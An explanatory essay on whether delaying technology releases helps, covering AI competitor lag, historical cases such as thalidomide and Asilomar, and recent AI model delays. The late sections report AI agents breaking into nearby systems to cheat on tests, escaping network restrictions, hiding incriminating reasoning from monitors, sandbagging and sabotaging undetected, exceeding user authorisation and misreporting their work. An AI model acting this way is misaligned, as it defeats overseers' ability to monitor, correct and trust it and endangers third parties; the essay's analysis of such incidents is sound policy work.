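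The buffer gets longer if the ability spreads later or if people recognise earlier that it is coming. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that is very good at hacking, and a competitor will publish the weights of an equally good one in May. The buffer lasts one month if the first developer publishes its own weights in February, and three if it waits until April. Waiting until August extends the buffer to only four months, because the competitor's release ends it in May. A test that showed the previous October what the model would be able to do would add three months of preparation time without anyone delaying a release.

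Several people and groups have estimated how long competitors take to catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from each open-weight model's release to the first day a closed model on public sale had matched its score on a broad index. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports looser figures from Amodei.

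| Who is behind whom | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, behind closed models when released in November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, behind closed models when released in December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models behind closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
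| Open models behind the leading models, 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones | rarely more than 6–12 months | Amodei, in Freedom Bunker |
| Leading American developers behind one another | rarely more than a few months | Amodei, in Freedom Bunker |

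On these estimates, a developer that keeps its weights private can expect a buffer of a few months. The lag has shortened since the start of 2025, when the UK institute put it at six to ten months. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it could grow to nine months for Chinese models, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

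Benchmarks may also make the lag look too short. Raschka puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind when it came out. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought six months was more likely, because the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a developer keeps a model for two months before selling it, people inside the company get two more months' warning than the table shows.

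The lag can be longer still for the abilities that matter most. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The benchmark, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The American models were tested with their safeguards off, so paying customers would have got less help from them with such attacks.

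The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in capability at some times than at others. Zvi remarks that although Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "the months are denser now", because AI is improving faster. Defenders don't get more working time in each month, so a hospital that needs half a year to replace an old computer system still needs that long however quickly models improve.

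### How rivals respond to a delay

The example of the hacking model assumed that the competitor's date was fixed. In practice, one developer's decision can change what the others do.

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the speed of competition. They predicted that waiting another six months, and launching more quietly than the company had launched GPT-3, would reduce acceleration. OpenAI reported this in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. It did not wait the six months, so nobody can check the prediction. OpenAI also said that a quiet launch may achieve little when a product does something new that anybody can try.

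Releases also help rivals more directly, because competitors can train models on a released model's answers, a technique called distillation. Chinese developers appear to have gained a good deal from it, though several of them dispute this. If followers depend on the leader in this way, they are delayed too when the leader releases later. In the hacking example, a developer that waited an extra month might delay the competitor's model from May to June.

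However, rivals may use a delay to get ahead. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. 80,000 Hours argues that delaying alone will set a company back further as AI does more of the research. If OpenAI stops for a month today, its rivals get about a month ahead. If AI could do all of a rival's research, that rival might make several months' progress in the same time.

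Amodei accepts that companies in democracies cannot slow down by more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, but wants an extra year or two. Lifland and colleagues argue, however, that slower American companies would slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal. For the same reason, Westover thinks the American lead is larger than it looks. If they are right, the United States could slow down by more than its present lead without falling behind, though nobody knows by how much. It would still not get the many years that Lifland considers necessary unless China slowed down too.

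Qian doubts that any lead would make American officials comfortable. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Other companies have been more receptive. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The companies give up little by expressing support until a rule binds them, and each still has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first.

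### What people lose by waiting

How much a delay harms the public depends on the model. Most customers had other models to use when Claude Fable 5 went offline in June, so postponing one company's model may do little harm. But a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws may have no close substitute, as the defenders who lost Claude Mythos 5 found, and holding it back can leave some flaws unrepaired.

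80,000 Hours points out that if work on more powerful models stopped, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit these models. Limits on training and internal research would therefore disrupt today's users less than a late release would, and they would probably postpone the danger by more.

Delays could do more harm in the future. Amodei, who has called for a slowdown, also believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. If a slowdown postponed such cures by a year, people would die who would otherwise have lived. A three-month delay to a chatbot would probably not postpone cures by three months, since scientists would still have the previous model and the developer could give some of them early access to the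 new one.

Some people fear that AI progress would not restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would frighten them away. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate risk of human extinction, a trade few people would accept. The point about investors is more plausible for an industry-wide halt than for one company postponing a product. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also considers it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, but sees pacing as a way to avoid this, because governments could speed up or slow down AI depending on how well they were coping.

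### The case for releasing early

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems early and often, watching how people use them, and correcting faults before the next release. In February 2023 Altman argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand, adapt to and regulate AI. Supporters of early release and of delay therefore both want society to have more time, but they disagree about whether people adapt better before they have a technology or while they are using it.

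Real use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company's standard tests had not detected the problem, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, so a longer look before release might have caught it too. Learning by release works best under the conditions Collingridge set, when harms appear quickly and do little damage before the developer can correct them. It is much better suited to a chatbot's flattery than to a model's ability to help somebody make a virus.

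Another argument for early release is that it raises public awareness, which helped make the EU's AI Act stricter. Westover worries that a rule that only blocked dangerous releases would discourage companies from showing what their models can do, and that people would then feel safer than they were. Developers could instead publish test results or let government inspectors see unreleased models, but reading a report about a chatbot would probably have moved the European Parliament less than using one did.

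Supporters of early release also fear a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a company's models improve by one step every three months. If it releases each one, people face four small steps in a year and have some time to adjust after each. If it waits a year and releases only the latest model, they face all four at once. This problem is serious if the company keeps developing models during the delay. It is smaller if development slows too, although chips and research ideas might still accumulate while companies were not allowed to use them.

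Staged release is partly meant to avoid that choice. In the versions described in *Staged release*, an online forum post, a developer releases a weaker model first, admits only a few users, or leaves out some of the features that make the model more powerful. The post's author was sceptical that this matters when each model is only slightly better than the last, or when a developer already tests its models thoroughly and watches for misuse, but had not seen any developer do all of that well. The author expected staged release to matter more once a small improvement could enable a catastrophe.

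Staged release can also give defenders a head start, if they are among the first users and can act on what they learn. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in AI's capabilities. If so, a few months' delay will mostly help those already able to respond. A large bank can repair its systems within weeks of a warning, but a small water company with no security staff may first need money and people.

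## What did past delays of other technologies achieve?

We can better judge whether people used a delay well after it has ended. In the second half of the twentieth century, regulators and scientists delayed a sleeping pill, a method of combining genes from different species, genetically modified crops and supersonic airliners. For each delay, it helps to ask what people learned while waiting, who they learned it from, and what was lost by waiting.

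### Thalidomide in the United States

In September 1960 the American drug company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany since 1957. Frances Kelsey's supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review, so they gave the application to her, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. If she raised no objection within sixty days, Merrell could start selling the drug. Each time she found the application incomplete, the company had to add to it and the sixty days started again.

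In recollections published by the FDA, Kelsey describes the evidence as poor. Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, many of which were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus, and asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe throughout pregnancy. The company offered to print a warning but not to carry out a study. Its representative, who wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, argued that with so many people taking it, doctors would already have noticed any problem.

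On 30 November 1961 Merrell told Kelsey that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. The drug harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The FDA found 17 affected children in the United States, and about half of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

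Kelsey says the news surprised her, because she had objected "on theoretical grounds". Her refusals kept the drug off sale, but the evidence of its effects came from countries that had released it. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist, spent six weeks in Germany in early 1962. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, she learned that the mothers of affected children had usually taken thalidomide, while the children of American servicemen seemed unaffected because US army hospitals did not use it.

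The American delay could also have provided a clue. Kelsey recalls that a researcher, Weicker, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen more of the deformities appearing in Germany. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. But Weicker thought Americans could already buy thalidomide, so he ruled it out as the cause. If every country had waited, and companies had done no more research, doctors would have discovered the danger later. Taussig wanted companies to test drugs on pregnant animals.

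The delay was also incomplete, because Merrell gave more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and told some of them not to worry much about keeping records. A staged release should let a company contact every user, but in December 1961 Merrell warned only 37 of these doctors. The FDA did not get the full list of doctors until April 1962, and by then hundreds of pregnant women had taken the drug. The count of 17 children is probably too low, because about 100 Americans have since identified themselves as survivors.

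If Kelsey had let the first sixty days run out, Merrell could have sold thalidomide for a year before the German withdrawal, in a country with more than three times West Germany's population. New drugs take time to come into wide use, so she probably prevented hundreds of cases rather than thousands. The wait did patients little harm, because they could take other sedatives. Merrell did have one good argument, that people usually survived an overdose of thalidomide, while many died from overdoses of barbiturates.

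### Medicines that came late or never

After the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress quickly and unanimously passed a drug law it had argued over for years. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and could no longer start selling it just because the FDA's review deadline had passed. They also had to send the FDA safety evidence before testing a drug on people, and patients had to consent to the tests.

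The economist Sam Peltzman thought the law did more harm than good. He counted about 42 new chemical medicines a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he compared what patients lost by missing out on effective drugs with the money they saved by not buying useless ones. He found that the loss was much larger than the savings, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic summary, values the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300–400 million a year.

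Critics replied that researchers were running out of easy discoveries, which would have reduced the number of new drugs anyway. Other economists tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly. They found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but further in the United States. So the law probably caused part of the American decline.

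Peltzman may also have underestimated how many useless drugs the law kept out. Doctors often can't tell whether a drug works, because many patients recover without it. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 drugs it had approved before 1962, it judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. This makes Peltzman's estimate look less secure but doesn't refute it, because useless drugs that hardly anyone buys waste little money.

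Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the older law, which already required evidence of safety, so Peltzman's estimate doesn't measure what was lost by stopping it. It is better evidence that a demanding approval process can discourage companies from developing new products at all, a loss that doesn't show up in how long each product waited.

Officials may underestimate the harm done by delay, because the public sees the children injured by a drug like thalidomide, while most people who die without a delayed drug never know that it could have saved them. According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, policymakers gave studies like Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly reception". The harm also varies enormously between products. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delaying one more sedative by a few months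 would have done very little harm by comparison.

### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, told a summer school in Sicily about his plan to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people then argued about the hazards until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying such recombinant DNA might escape from the laboratory and spread cancer.

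In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses. The following February about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. For the riskier experiments, scientists would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines for the scientists it funded. It began to loosen them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

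Scientists used the pause mainly to agree on rules. Most of the evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared came after they went back to work. In the late 1970s, for example, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do this kind of experiment, so a longer pause would have postponed the evidence that justified looser rules.

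The pause held because few laboratories could do the experiments yet, most of those depended on government grants and on publishing their results, and nobody had a product to sell. It also helped that the letter covered only some experiments and proposed a meeting where scientists would decide what to do next. A longer pause would have been harder to maintain. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter, but by the time of the meeting he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg opposed the pause, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. The history magazine Distillations reports that Watson later called it "a silly emotional response".

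The pause delayed work at some laboratories by a few months. The precautions that followed lasted longer, and scientists had worried about their drawbacks from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an earlier meeting at which Francis Black, of Yale, warned that safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and argued for accepting some risk even if several people died. American regulators approved the first medicine from recombinant DNA, human insulin, in 1982, so the wait did not hold the technology back for long.

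Critics say the Asilomar meeting left out too much, including biological weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that an international treaty banning these weapons came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. But the Soviet Union had joined the treaty while secretly expanding its weapons programme, and a pause among scientists who published their work could not affect research hidden from outsiders.

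The organisers also concentrated on laboratory safety, leaving little room for questions about who would control genetic engineering or whether anyone should alter human beings. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to consider the concerns of people around the world (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025). Many Americans did not accept that scientists should settle the matter among themselves. By 1977 activists wanted to ban the research and legislators wanted to control it, and Berg described the experience as "nightmarish and disastrous".

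### Modified crops in the European Union

In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops, without passing a formal ban. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling such crops and tracing them through the food supply. Once those rules were in place, the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn in May 2004. In 2006, ruling on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, the World Trade Organization found that the EU had delayed approvals without good reason.

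The moratorium lasted less than six years, and the governments got the rules they had asked for. But few European farmers ever grew the crops. The only one they still grow commercially, mostly in Spain, is a type of maize that the EU approved in 1998. The German company BASF won approval for a modified potato in 2010, gave up selling it in Europe two years later and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban farmers from growing even approved crops, and more than half of them did.

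Europeans had plenty of new evidence by then, most of it from countries that had gone ahead with genetically modified crops. Farmers worldwide were planting close to 200 million hectares of them a year, mainly in the Americas, and European livestock were eating imported modified soya. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no good evidence that eating these crops was riskier than eating conventional ones, but it reported that some weeds had become resistant to the herbicides used with them.

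This evidence had little effect on European policy, partly because safety was never the only objection. Many opponents disliked industrial farming or the power of seed companies, which no feeding study could have addressed. For them the restrictions were a political choice that could be reasonable without further evidence. The delay also affected who took part in the later debate, because few farmers grew the crops and so few had a reason to defend them, while organic farmers and some food companies had built their businesses on avoiding them. The EU's ban on snus has lasted for much the same reason.

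Newer methods such as gene editing can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. But in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms also covered gene-edited plants. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted separate rules for them, which Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the most radical change to EU law in this field in three decades.

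The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes new rules that divide edited plants into two groups. Regulators will treat a plant as conventional if they confirm that it has only a few changes, of a kind that ordinary breeding could also have produced. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and national governments can still forbid farmers to grow them. Any plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide goes into this stricter group. The law took effect in July 2026, but the European Commission says the old rules will cover edited plants until 17 July 2028.

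The EU has loosened its policy by creating a category for newer plants and leaving its decision about the older ones in place. The reform does little for most of the crops that governments argued about in 1998, because they were engineered to tolerate herbicides or kill insects. By the time farmers can use the new rules, the dispute will have lasted almost thirty years.

### Supersonic flight over land

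In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, three years before the British and French airliner Concorde carried its first paying passengers. A supersonic aircraft produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the ban partly to opinion surveys about the noise. In 1964 the government had tested people's reactions by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing eight booms a day for about six months. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with it.

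The harm from sonic booms was obvious early, unlike the harm from thalidomide, so the FAA did not have to wait for more evidence before banning civil supersonic flights over land. The ban was also easy to impose because no airline had supersonic aircraft yet. It spared residents sonic booms from airliners for half a century. The losses from the ban are harder to estimate because Concorde might have failed anyway. Pan Am and TWA dropped their plans to buy it in January 1973, before the ban, and only 14 ever entered airline service. The ban never applied over the ocean, which makes up most of the New York to London route that supporters of lifting the ban promise to fly in three hours. It did rule out supersonic flights on routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and those routes might have given manufacturers a reason to develop quieter aircraft.

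The FAA's main mistake was to limit speed when the problem was noise. A company that built a quieter supersonic aircraft would still have broken the rule by flying it at supersonic speed over land. The FAA acknowledged at the time that the rule might change as technology improved (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026), but did not say how quiet an aircraft would have to be.

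In February 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without its boom reaching the ground. At the right height and speed, and in the right weather, the air bends the shock wave back upwards. That June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flights over land by 3 December 2025. The agency missed the deadline, but in July 2026 it proposed to replace the ban with a noise limit, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). Under the proposed limit, a boom could add no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure at ground level, compared with nearly 2 pounds for Concorde. The FAA still has to write rules for take-off and landing, and hopes to finish both those and the overland rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land*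 (2026).

While the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land was in force, engineers learned how to avoid the sonic boom, partly through test flights that the FAA specially permitted. But much of the progress came from better computer models of the atmosphere, developed for other reasons. The ban postponed the noise but probably did little to help anyone prevent it.

### When waiting taught something

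Waiting helped Kelsey because thalidomide was already in use in other countries. One country or company can learn this way while another takes the risk. If everybody waits, somebody has to produce the evidence on purpose, as the researchers who fed bacteria to mice did. The people in charge must also be willing to change their minds. European ministers had far more evidence about modified maize in 2015 than Kelsey had about thalidomide in 1961, but it influenced their decisions less.

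A deadline can help by making officials explain what they are waiting for. Because Merrell could start selling after sixty days, Kelsey had to write to the company each time with her specific objections. The scientists who paused their experiments had a meeting to prepare for. In 1973 the FAA set neither an end date nor a noise limit for its ban, so it did not have to justify the ban again at regular intervals. But officials can miss a deadline. Kelsey had heard that the agency once let the sixty days pass by mistake, and the company got its approval automatically.

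## What have delays of AI releases achieved so far?

AI developers have held models back only for weeks or months and have usually said what they were waiting for, whereas the FAA kept its ban on supersonic flight over land for half a century without saying how quiet an aircraft would have to be. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue a news story far more convincingly than earlier programs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only a small version, with 124 million weights, and withheld the full one, with 1.5 billion. A version with 355 million weights followed in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after announcing it.

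In the meantime, OpenAI and several outside groups studied the smaller versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the models. The full model scored 6.9 out of 10 and the August version 6.7, so the last increase in size made little difference. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could retrain GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but did not think this was accurate enough to rely on alone.

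In August, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. In September, the software company Salesforce published the weights of a slightly larger model. By November, when OpenAI released the full model, anyone could already download one like it, so the last stage of the delay postponed access very little.

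OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused, and that releasing the model in stages had left time to study the risks between versions. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked, but it is more likely that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, since nothing dramatic happened after the full release either. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disagrees that this makes the caution a mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of using a blog post to rewrite the history of GPT-2, and that he thought the post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection is reasonable, because in February 2019 nobody had done the studies that made GPT-2 look fairly harmless.

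### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but not to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Anthropic hoped these organisations could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

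Within a month, most of the partners had each found hundreds of flaws they considered serious, and together they had found more than ten thousand. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in making its model look powerful, but the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

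Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms checked most of the findings that people had reviewed by 22 May.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
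| Checked flaws that were real and also high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, some of them unchecked | about 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

If the unchecked findings were as accurate as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had repaired about 2% of them. Anthropic says the number is low partly because many maintainers had only just heard about the flaws and some repair their software without announcing it. It also describes a shortage of people. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check that no repair exists and write a report, and the maintainer then needs about two weeks on average to produce a patch. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had yet to report another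 827 confirmed flaws.

Companies repairing their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model weaker than Mythos that anybody could buy. Finding flaws had become easy even without Mythos, and a project's results depended mainly on whether it had staff to repair them.

The public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic follows the software industry's usual practice of giving maintainers about 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. A volunteer maintainer who received a report on the first day of Project Glasswing would still have been within those 90 days when Fable came out. The government withdrew Fable on 12 June. Anthropic had not planned this, and it kept the model off the market for less than three more weeks.

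This comparison makes the head start look shorter than it was, because Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Competitors were also some way behind, as government tests of Kimi K3 in July showed. Even so, an overloaded volunteer maintainer gains little from an extra month. Funding repairs might have achieved more than a longer delay, and Anthropic started working with a foundation that helps maintainers sort through reports.

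According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

### GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government began to influence release dates. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, the government asked it to limit the release at first, and it did. Officials had used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline the same month, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing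 system in practice.

Nobody outside the government can say much about what it learned. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the government was still withholding information about the framework in early November. OpenAI improved its safeguards for GPT-5.6, adding detectors that examine the model's internal activity for signs of hacking. But it had strengthened its safeguards with every launch since February, so it would probably have done this without the request.

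The restriction had no effect on foreign developers such as Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2 at about the same time. It also could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test, and a rule about public release does not make internal tests safer.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next delay covered internal work as well as release. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it had adopted in 2023 for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems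 given only a general goal. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. It then allowed smaller runs to continue under stricter rules, and did not restart a larger one until 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. It had not given a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much later than planned the model came out.

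During those weeks OpenAI moved risky work into more isolated computer systems and extended its automatic monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a series of detectors that look for things like data theft or attempts to disable safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the model's work. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, and that need continues after release.

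OpenAI also tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in these tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement would not stop a persistent attacker on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses other detectors and applies stricter limits to accounts that look suspicious.

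Another test imitated the conditions that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and left them a way to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra can often tell when it is in a test, so it might behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

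The delay did not produce all these gains. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining, which it must have finished long before August. The isolation and monitoring resulted more clearly from the delay, but they did not remove the problem. In late September, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that an agent had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and that OpenAI had temporarily halted similar work on its most capable systems. The company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

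Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes down while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to hide what it was doing, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because it broke safety rules less often. That may have been reasonable for Astra, but a developer who relies on monitoring would probably need more than four weeks to reverse this trend.

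At launch, OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. It admitted that this would prevent some legitimate security work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). Most other customers lost little by the delay, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were already available. OpenAI did not obviously lose much either, because Astra beat both models in most of OpenAI's own comparisons (Patience, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*).

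### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, but more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at telling users what it had done. Saachi Jain, who runs OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's standard on these points, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

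Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and one that may break rules to get past them all. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, adds that the decision came during a run of embarrassing disclosures, including that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and several American government websites. OpenAI therefore also had commercial reasons for caution, since businesses are unlikely to pay for an assistant that misreports its own work. This makes the decision weaker evidence than the Mythos delay that a company will give up revenue for the public's safety.

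OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. The company said it would use the time to investigate what had gone wrong.

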